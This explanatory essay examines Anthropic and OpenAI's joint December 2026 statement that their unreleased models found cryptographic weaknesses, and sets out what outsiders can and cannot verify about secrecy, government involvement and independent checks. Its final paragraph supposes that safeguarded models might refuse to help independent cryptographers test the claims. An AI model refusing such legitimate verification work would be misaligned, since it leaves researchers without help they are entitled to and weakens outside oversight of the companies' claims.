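On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

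Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026), a post on a personal blog, separates the very little that readers can check from what they must take on trust.

| What the companies claim | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|
| They reported the weaknesses to the US government | US agencies referred publicly to such disclosures on December 2 |
| The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers | The companies' own assessment; the standards body, NIST, commented publicly on research that Anthropic had reported, apparently its published papers |
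| There is no immediate threat to the public | US agencies agree, but haven't named the cryptography either |
| The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's published work on lattices, a branch of mathematics behind the new standards | The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees, but doesn't explain how she knows |
| Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | A date, with no stated way to check it |

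In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) adds that nobody has announced whether the flaws weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely. Without that information, rumours spread, including claims that the financial system was days or weeks from exposure. Secrecy kept details from attackers, but it also made the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat harder to believe.

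The companies had good reason to withhold the method, because the December weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on now, and replacing it takes time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, described attacks on two other algorithms, but those attacks affected no system in use.

The July attacks also show that publication lets outsiders check some results more easily than others. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could check the attack on the HAWK signature scheme by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The other attack, a faster way to break a reduced version of the AES cipher, was harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help here, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

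The companies could show that the attack in the December findings works, without revealing the method, by solving a fresh problem set by outside cryptographers. That wouldn't test the claim that matters most to the public, which is that the attack can't yet do serious damage. To test that claim, someone independent would have to study the method and try to improve it. A few outside cryptographers could do this under a confidentiality agreement, provided they could publish their conclusion.

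Accounts of the government's role conflict. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes such reports. No one has published a written request, so outsiders can't tell what the agency asked for, or whether a company that continued the research was ignoring the government.

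*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) separates how to disclose discoveries from whether to slow research, two questions that people tend to merge in this dispute. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument doesn't obviously depend on that commercial interest.

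Goldwasser's argument supports temporary secrecy about methods, which is close to Anthropic's original case for restricting Mythos. It doesn't support leaving the companies and the government as the only judges of the danger. On November 30 the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel Goldwasser praises, urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The panel was responding to Anthropic's lattice papers, but the same information would help outsiders judge the December claims, and companies could publish much of it without revealing the attack itself.

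Tool dependence may make those claims even harder to check. In the joint statement, both companies promise stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. An independent cryptographer checking whether the danger is as limited as the companies claim would be trying to develop such an attack, and the leading models might refuse to help.
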